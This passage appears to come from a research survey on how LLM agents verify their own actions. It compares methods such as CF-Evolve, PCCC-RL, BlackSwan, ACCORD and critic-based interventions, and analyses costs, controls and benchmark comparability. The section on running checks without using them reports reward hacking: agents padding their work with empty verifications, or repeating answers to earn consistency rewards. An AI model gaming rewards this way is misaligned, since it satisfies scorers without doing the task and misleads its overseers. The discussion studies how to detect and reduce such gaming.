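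Suppose the first solution is wrong, one alternative is right and the other is wrong. The rewards are 0, 1.7 and 0, which average 0.57. Training makes the successful repair more likely (+1.13) and the other two solutions less likely (−0.57 each). The first solution doesn't receive any of the repair bonus, so training doesn't directly reward the model for making a mistake in order to fix it.

The abstract reports gains of 6.7 to 12.4 percentage points over ordinary step-by-step prompting, but the paper's tables for primary-school maths show much smaller gains. With two alternatives, Llama-3.2-1B improved by about 2.5 points from 33%, and Qwen2-0.5B rose from 8.4% to 10.8%. Two larger models improved by only 0.2 points. Adding a third alternative reduced the 1B model's gain to 0.9 points, because the critiques increasingly contradicted one another.

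How much of this came from self-questioning is also unclear. The paper describes the comparison model in one place as trained without the critiques and in another as only prompted. If it was only prompted, ordinary training on the known answers could explain the whole gain. Parab adds that most of the improvement remains when the model no longer receives the self-questioning prompt, but gives no figures. If so, the model would have learned to give better first answers, which is useful but different from learning to check them. The method has no results outside mathematics, although Parab suggests that agents could use it to question a tool call before running it.

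### Correcting errors without spoiling right answers

A model that questions everything will change some correct answers to wrong ones. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning*, include this risk in the training objective. Their system, CF-Evolve, has three roles. A Solver answers the question, a Proposer suggests how the case might have been different, and a Verifier checks each suggestion against reference material. The Solver then reconsiders the original case using the accepted suggestions. Only the Proposer is trainable.

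The Proposer can make three kinds of change:

- It can alter which evidence is available, or when. For example, it might remove a heart scan from a patient's record.
- It can keep the evidence and offer a different explanation for it.
- It can change an action, such as the treatment the patient received.

In one case, the Solver identified severe acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood, and estimated that the patient had an 85% chance of dying in hospital. It then received a hand-written suggestion that the acidosis might come from a reversible metabolic problem rather than continuing shock. The Solver lowered its estimate to 14%, and the patient survived.

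A suggestion that changes the Solver's mind isn't necessarily a good one. Han and colleagues write the effect on accuracy as

gain = P(wrong answer becomes right) − P(right answer becomes wrong).

If suggestions correct 12 answers in 100 and spoil 9, accuracy rises by only 3 points despite 21 changes. A reward for changing the answer would count all 21 as successes. The Proposer's reward is instead

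λ_C r_C + s if the revised answer is right, and

λ_C r_C + min(s, 0) if it is wrong.

The term r_C is positive when the Solver corrects an error or keeps a right answer, and negative otherwise. The term s adds smaller rewards, such as one for a plausible suggestion and one for raising the probability of the true answer. Because of the minimum, a plausible suggestion gets no extra reward if it leaves the Solver with a wrong answer.

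Before this stage, the Proposer learns from written examples, some of which show when to leave a decision alone. On a set of medical diagnosis questions, a Proposer trained on 400 examples and one trained on 533 each led the Solver to correct 36 errors. The one trained on 533 did better only because it didn't lead the Solver to change any correct answers to wrong ones.

A Proposer trained on about 3,000 examples helped the frozen Solver predict deaths in hospital nearly as well as a Solver fine-tuned on 41,886 examples. The Proposer's suggestions raised AUROC, the chance that a patient who dies gets a higher risk score than one who survives, by 4.7 points for deaths within a day and by 6.6 points for deaths within a week, which are harder to predict.

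Stored suggestions from earlier cases transferred less well to new business questions, where they raised accuracy from 56.5% to 57.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the suggestions contained numbers specific to the old case and supported its original answer, so they were of little use on a new one.

All these tests used fixed cases in medicine, business and fact-checking. Despite the paper's title, none involved an agent that acts on its environment and sees the result. The Solver gets no new observations about the case, so a suggestion can only prompt it to reconsider the evidence it already has.

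### Learning to run a check without using it

Training can also produce a model that runs checks but ignores the results. If each search or verification earns a reward, the model can score well just by adding more of them. Meng criticises existing rewards for crediting steps that look like verification without estimating whether those steps contribute to success. In reward hacking, an agent satisfies the scoring program without properly doing the task. CVT-RL cut the measured rate of reward hacking from 7.2% to 3.9%. Human reviewers put the rate at 4.6% for CVT-RL and 8.1% for the rival method with the same information.

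Rewards for consistency have a similar weakness, since a model can earn them by repeating its first answer, as in Lin and colleagues' experiment. Vashishtha and colleagues' fine-tuned models had a milder form of this problem. They had learned what a counterfactual solution looks like, but on unfamiliar programs some assumed a value for the hidden number instead of inferring it.

Assigning credit to a check by replaying the task with a different action in its place discourages empty checks, because an agent that ignores a check's result succeeds just as often without it. But this method also gives a weak training signal for useful checks. If a guest cancels before one dinner in ten and a search catches 80% of cancellations, the search changes the outcome in only 8% of tasks. In the rest, it receives about as much credit as an empty check, so the agent may need many examples to learn its value.

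After training their agents, Meng and colleagues tested whether the agents' answers depended on the evidence. They edited the passages and recorded how often the agents correctly kept or changed their answers. The table gives the results in percent.

| Edit to the evidence | Right response | Final result only | Predicted credit | C3 | PCCC-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword it | Keep the answer | 85.6 | 89.2 | 90.0 | 92.2 |
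| Add something irrelevant | Keep the answer | 91.0 | 93.1 | 92.5 | 93.8 |
| Delete a necessary fact | Find other support or decline | 63.5 | 68.7 | 73.2 | 74.8 |
| Change a relation, such as "founded" to "funded" | Change the answer | 58.8 | 65.8 | 67.4 | 69.4 |
| Change the scope, such as "none" to "not all" | Change the answer | 50.6 | 55.9 | 62.8 | 62.3 |
| Change a value, such as a date | Change the answer | 61.0 | 64.8 | 66.4 | 71.0 |

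In one example, the first passage states that Mara Lin founded a museum, and the second states that she was born in Bellhaven. The question is where the museum's founder was born. Without the second passage, the agent trained on predicted credit still answered "Bellhaven" and cited the first passage. The agent trained with PCCC-RL replied that the evidence didn't give her birthplace.

Training with replays therefore made answers depend more on the evidence, although the best agent still responded wrongly to about a quarter of the deletions. It also did not pad its work with extra checks. On HotpotQA, it took 5.9 actions per question, and 6.0% of them repeated an earlier one, compared with 6.2 actions and 9.6% repeated for the agent trained on the final result.

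These edits don't isolate the effect of the verification tool, because an agent could ignore the tool and notice a missing passage by reading the text. Removing the special credit for verification lowered the score on MuSiQue by 1.1 points, so rewarding those steps seems to help training, but this doesn't show that the finished agent relies on the tool's replies. Mouseli and Moayedi's swap of written reasoning suggests a more direct test, in which a developer would leave the passages unchanged, switch only the tool's reply from "supported" to "unsupported", and see whether the agent's answer changes.

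## Measuring whether a check improves decisions

A check can spot mistakes well and still make an agent perform worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, the critic, to warn when an agent was heading for failure. Given one step from a failing run and one from a successful run, the critic rated the step from the failing run as riskier about 94% of the time. But when its warnings could cause an agent's last action to be undone, one agent's success rate on questions that need facts from several passages fell from 64% to 38%.

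### What to count

Task success is the obvious measure. AppWorld measures both the share of tasks completed and the share of scenarios in which the agent completes all three versions of a job, each with different users and data. Oh and colleagues found that, with Qwen3.5-27B on the harder tasks, the agent completed 72.4% of scenarios with BlackSwan and 43.2% without it.

Success alone doesn't show what the check contributed. A study also needs the rates of false acceptance and false rejection, the evidence the check gathered, and the resources it used. False acceptances and rejections are hard to count because that requires knowing which actions were wrong, and AppWorld's tests grade only the final state. The table compares ACCORD and BlackSwan on what Oh and colleagues could measure. A new read is one the agent had not already made.

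| Measure | ACCORD | BlackSwan |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all checked actions rejected | 8.4% | 54.4% |
| Rejected the task-ending action, in tasks that failed | 1.8% | 20.7% |
| Rejected the task-ending action, in tasks that succeeded | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| New reads per check, in tasks that succeeded | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| New reads per check, in tasks that failed | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Required changes left undone, per 100 tasks | 24.9 | 16.1 |

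BlackSwan read more in the tasks that went wrong, while ACCORD read slightly less. ACCORD still makes agents read more than they would without it. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini had made an average of 40.2 reads by its tenth write on the normal tasks with ACCORD, compared with 24.3 without. But the number of reads is a poor measure of a check's quality, because a read that could not reveal the mistake only adds work.

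BlackSwan rejects more than half of the actions it checks, and some of these rejections are debatable. In the task about cancelled meetings, it rejected the code for the first alarm partly because the code left out the second. The agent might have dealt with the second alarm in its next step.

### When a check is worth running

The value of a check depends on how often it prevents a loss and how often it gets in the way:

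value = p × q × L − (1 − p) × f × W − c.

- p is the chance that the proposed action is wrong.
- q is the chance that the check catches a wrong action and the agent then corrects it.
- L is the loss that the correction avoids.
- f is the chance that the check rejects a right action.
- W is the cost of such a false rejection, such as a delay or a worse replacement.
- c is the cost of running the check.

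The check is worth running if the value is positive, which means that

p > (fW + c) / (qL + fW).

For the dinner bill, rereading the invitation has q = 0 for a cancellation, so it can only be a net loss. How much harm each of the two kinds of mistake does matters as much as how often it happens. For example, CIVeX's benchmark penalised refusing a good action so lightly that refusing everything scored well.

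The rejection rates for the action that ends a task can serve as first estimates of q and f. For illustration, suppose 20% of attempts to finish are premature, stopping one saves $10, a false rejection costs $1, and each check costs $0.05.

- BlackSwan: 0.2 × 0.207 × $10 − 0.8 × 0.029 × $1 − $0.05 = $0.34 per task.
- ACCORD: 0.2 × 0.018 × $10 − 0.8 × 0.041 × $1 − $0.05 = −$0.05 per task.

On these figures, BlackSwan's last check is worth running if at least 4% of attempts to finish are premature, while ACCORD's is worth running only if at least 41% are. A rejection by BlackSwan raises the chance that the work is unfinished from 20% to 64%. An approval is much less informative, lowering that chance only to 17%.

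### Why these are not plain error rates

This calculation treats a rejection in a successful task as a mistake, but the rejection may be the reason the task succeeded. Suppose an agent tries to finish with one alarm still on. The check rejects the attempt, the agent turns the alarm off, and the task passes. The rejection was right, yet it counts towards the 2.9%. The 20.7% has the opposite problem, because those rejections may have been right but did not prevent the tasks from failing.

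At these rates, BlackSwan would complete 847 of 1,000 harder tasks and the rebuilt ACCORD 635. BlackSwan would reject an attempt to finish in about 25 successful tasks and 32 failed ones, and ACCORD in about 26 and 7. Each system's last check would therefore have saved between zero and about 25 tasks, depending on how many of the rejections in successful tasks were rescues.

Oh and colleagues conclude from these rates that BlackSwan's verdicts track the outcome better. The rates show that BlackSwan detected more of the failures that remained, but not which system's last check prevented more failures. A developer could measure that by copying the environment at each rejection, then enforcing the rejection in one copy and taking the original action in the other.

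### Counting rescued and spoiled tasks

Vasudev and colleagues compare whole runs instead. They run the same tasks with and without the critic, then count recoveries, which only the agent with the critic completes, and disruptions, which only the agent without it completes. If p is now the share of tasks that fail without the critic, r is the share of those that recover, and d is the share of the other tasks that the critic disrupts, then

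change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d.

The change is positive only if p > d / (r + d). When an agent already succeeds at most tasks, there are few failures for the critic to correct and many successes it could turn into failures.

In the experiments, after a warning, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and told the agent that it was likely to fail. Each method ran with and without an adjustment to the critic's confidence, making four versions. The table shows the percentage of HotPotQA questions that each of three agents answered correctly.

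| Agent's model | No critic | Best of the four versions | Ceiling with perfect warnings | Ceiling with a perfect choice between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0 | 54.7 | 64.7 | 68.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 75.0 | 77.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.5 | 68.0 | 75.0 |

Nearly all the harm came from warnings in the first two steps, when the agent was about to answer correctly. After a single undone action, an agent would often abandon a correct answer and start searching, which set off more warnings. Explaining the warning didn't reliably help. When MiniMax-M2.1 itself wrote the explanation of what might be wrong, its score fell further, from 36.7% to 24.7%.

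The same critic helped a little on ALFWorld, where agents nearly always failed because they were limited to 15 actions. In a pilot with 50 tasks, Qwen3-8B failed 89% of the time, the recovery rate was 12% and the disruption rate was 56%. The break-even failure rate was therefore 0.56 / 0.68, or 82%, and the formula predicts a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best version raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%.

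Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot before deploying a critic. That is sensible, but 50 tasks give only a rough estimate. The pilot's percentages would fit 150 unchecked runs with only 16 successes, nine of which the critic turned into failures, so the disruption rate depends on very few cases.

Chance also produces recoveries and disruptions, because an agent may fail a task on one run and complete it on the next. For Qwen3-8B on HotPotQA, always choosing the better of two runs adds 11 points, so a second attempt succeeds on about 26% of the questions the first one failed. Perfect warnings would recover only about 18% of them. These chance effects cancel out in the total on average, but they inflate r and d, so a pilot should also run the unchecked agent twice.

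BlackSwan raises success on the harder AppWorld tasks from 58.4% to 84.7%. By the same formula, it must recover at least 26.3 / 41.6, or 63%, of the tasks that the plain agent fails, and more if it disrupts any that the plain agent completes. BlackSwan probably does much better than the critic because it rejects an action based on something it has observed, such as a third cancellation, while the critic's standard warning gives the agent only a prediction of failure.

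### The errors that remain and the price of removing them

For every agent that Oh and colleagues tested, the most common error was failing to make a required change. An omission gives a verifier no proposed action to check, so the verifier can detect it only while looking into something else or when the agent tries to finish.

Even so, BlackSwan missed 35% fewer required changes than ACCORD. It also made 39% fewer changes with wrong values and 26% fewer changes the task didn't call for. Failed tasks fell more steeply, from 36.5 to 15.3 per 100 in the main comparison, so BlackSwan's failed tasks probably contain more errors each than ACCORD's.

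These improvements raise the cost per task. Oh and colleagues counted every token the models read or wrote and used the same prices for every model, charging eight times as much for a written token as for a read one. The costs therefore reflect each system's token use, not what each model's provider charges. On the harder tasks with Qwen3.5-27B, the plain agent cost $0.047 per task, ACCORD $0.130 and BlackSwan $0.447. Dividing BlackSwan's extra cost by the number of extra tasks it completes gives the average cost of each additional success.

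| Model | Plain agent, cost per task | BlackSwan, cost per task | Extra tasks completed per 100 | Cost per extra completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | $0.154 | $0.359 | 15.4 | $1.33 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | $0.053 | $0.302 | 20.9 | $1.19 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | $0.047 | $0.447 | 26.3 | $1.52 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | $0.041 | $0.363 | 6.0 | $5.37 |

The price is highest for GLM-5.3-Flash, which already completes 77.5% of the tasks without help. Stronger models make fewer errors for the check to catch, but the check costs about the same. Someone could still reasonably pay $5 to avoid sending money to the wrong person, but not to avoid misnaming a playlist. With written thinking off, BlackSwan on Qwen3.5-27B costs $0.366 per task and still completes 81.5%, so it keeps much of its benefit without the most expensive setting.

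### Controls that a study needs

An agent that runs a check also gets more text to read, another chance to choose and more computing time. Any of these could improve its results even if the check's verdicts were uninformative, so a study has to separate their effects from the effect of the verdicts.

The usual way to measure whether a check improves decisions is to compare it with a placebo. When a check adds a note to the prompt, the placebo can be a neutral note of the same length, like the one Chen and Chen used to show that extra text alone did not help their agents. When a check interrupts the agent, the placebo is an interruption at random. On HotPotQA, Qwen3-8B scored 57.0% without interruptions, 49.0% with random interruptions at the critic's usual rate, and 51.0% with the critic's own interruptions. Interrupting at random therefore lowered the score by eight points, and the critic's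 timing recovered about two of them.

Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Oh and colleagues tried rejecting actions at random. Doing so would be useful because even the weakest version of BlackSwan's check far outperformed the plain agent, and some of that improvement could come just from drafting the action again.

A study should also measure how well the agent would do with a perfect check. Chen and Chen did this by showing the agent each action's true outcome. In Vasudev and colleagues' experiment, perfect warnings would have added only 4.0 to 7.7 points on HotPotQA, so a more accurate critic could not have helped much. For a larger gain, the researchers would have had to change what happens after a warning.

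The unchecked agent should get as much computing as the checked one. On the harder tasks with Qwen3.5-27B, BlackSwan uses 9.4 times as much as the plain agent, so a fair comparison could let the plain agent attempt each task nine times in fresh copies of AppWorld and submit the most promising result. In tests by Oh and colleagues, BlackSwan without written thinking beats the other agents with it, which rules out longer reasoning as the explanation for its advantage. But that version still uses 7.7 times as much computing as the plain agent with thinking, so the comparison isn't equal.

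Results also vary between runs. MiniMax-M2.1 scored 61%, 69% and 62% in three unchecked runs on the same 100 HotPotQA questions, and GPT-6.1 Sol's results on ACED-Repair varied even more. Trying many versions also makes it more likely that one does well by chance. The gain on ALFWorld from 5.8% to 8.6% has a p-value of 0.014, but it is the best result of four versions, and a simple correction for testing four raises the p-value to 0.056.

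Reporting each task's result with and without the check makes a small study more informative. Qwen3.5-27B completed 96 of 109 ALFWorld games with ACCORD and 88 without it, but Jiang and colleagues report only these totals. If ACCORD turned eight failures into successes and no successes into failures, chance would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time. If it turned 14 failures into successes and six successes into failures, the totals would be the same, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time.

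### Why scores from different papers don't compare

Studies of ALFWorld disagree widely about how well an agent does with no check at all.

| Study | Model | Limit per game | Success without a check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasudev and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, GLM-4.7, MiniMax-M2.1 | 15 actions | 5.8 to 16.1 |
| Chen and Chen | Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-31B | 40 steps | 74.6 and 77.6 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B | not stated | 80.7 |
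| Oh and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B | 50 commands | 98.8 |

The last two rows use the same model, and neither paper explains the 18-point gap. The most likely reason is that the agents had different information before they started. Oh and colleagues' agent reasoned in writing, saw two worked games of the same type as its task, and could read a description of every command. The descriptions state that the player can carry only one object at a time and that an object with a similar name is a different type.

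ACCORD's check is meant to help with these mistakes. The examples in its ALFWorld prompt include an agent that tries to pick up a saltshaker while holding a pan, and one that needs a pencil but takes a pen. Oh and colleagues' instructions warned every agent about such mistakes, whether or not it had a check. Jiang and colleagues don't state how many worked games their agent saw, so the exact cause remains uncertain. They also used 109 games, while Chen and Chen's set of unseen games has 134.

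The plain agent's score limits how much any check can add. ACCORD scored 88.1% in its own paper, a gain of 7.4 points. In Oh and colleagues' set-up it scored 99.3%, a gain of only 0.5 points. The smaller gain doesn't mean that ACCORD had become less effective, because the plain agent made almost no errors for it to fix.

AppWorld scores also change when a different team runs the test. Jiang and colleagues reported that ACCORD scored 81.5% on the normal tasks with Qwen3.5-27B. When Oh and colleagues rebuilt ACCORD, it scored 79.4% with one worked demonstration in the prompt and 77.2% with three. On the harder tasks, the rebuilt version scored below the published result with one demonstration and slightly above it with three. The original paper doesn't specify the main agent's base prompt or how many reads each check may make, so Oh and colleagues had to choose both and couldn't trace the differences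 to any one choice.

Such details can affect scores more than the check does. With written thinking off, two extra demonstrations raised the rebuilt ACCORD's score on the harder tasks from 55.0% to 69.3%, a gain of 14.3 points. Adding ACCORD to the plain agent had raised the agent's score by only 7.0 points.

A rival method can also score badly for reasons that have little to do with its merits. Jiang and colleagues report 21.8% on the normal tasks for ACE, the system that gives an agent a playbook of advice. They ran it with GPT-5-mini, and the run ended early because the playbook outgrew the model's context. Oh and colleagues ran ACE with Qwen3.5-27B and got 80.2%.

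Comparing each system's gain over a plain agent in the same set-up is safer than comparing scores. On the harder AppWorld tasks with thinking on, ACCORD's gain was 6.7 points in its own paper and 5.1 points in the rerun with one demonstration. These gains are closer to each other than the scores are, though the ALFWorld results show that gains also depend on the starting point.

### Verifiers that only score

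A verifier can also compare finished runs instead of checking each action. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent attempts a task several times, a language model scores the attempts, and the system submits the one with the highest score. The model rates each run on a 20-level scale. As in Chen and Chen's experiment, the score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, but the system also averages over several criteria and repeated evaluations. For coding tasks, the criteria are whether the run meets the requirements, whether its output has the right format and whether its logs show errors.

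Averaging over the probabilities avoids ties. In one task from Terminal-Bench V2, a set of jobs for agents that work in a command line, two runs rewrote a slow database query. One run waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. The other tested its query only on a new database it had made, and its answer was wrong. A judge that picked a single rating from 1 to 5 gave both runs the same rating in 88 of 100 trials. With 20 levels and averaging, the verifier preferred the correct run in 77 of 100.

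Across many pairs of runs, the verifier picked the successful one up to 78.3% of the time. The next table shows the results of using it to choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench V2, or among one attempt by each of three models on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs.

| Benchmark | Average single attempt (%) | Verifier's choice (%) | Perfect choice (%) | Share of the possible gain |
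|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 83.1 | 86.5 | 92.1 | 38% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 76.1 | 78.2 | 84.4 | 25% |

On SWE-Bench Verified, the best of the three models scored 76.8% by itself, so choosing among all three added only 1.4 points to that.

This method can't spoil a run by interrupting it, and Vasudev and colleagues prefer it when the disruption rate is higher than the recovery rate. However, it needs a separate copy of the environment for each attempt. An agent can't send five versions of the dinner requests to real guests and then keep the best. The verifier also gathers no new evidence. If one attempt had searched the messages and found the cancellation, the verifier could select it, but if all five had relied on the invitation, every available answer would be wrong.

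Kwok and colleagues suggest also using the scores during a run, so that a developer can stop an agent that is going wrong. In successful runs on Terminal-Bench V2, the score tended to rise from step to step, with an average rank correlation of 0.85. But it also tended to rise in failed runs, where the correlation was 0.77, so a rising score is weak evidence that the next action is safe.
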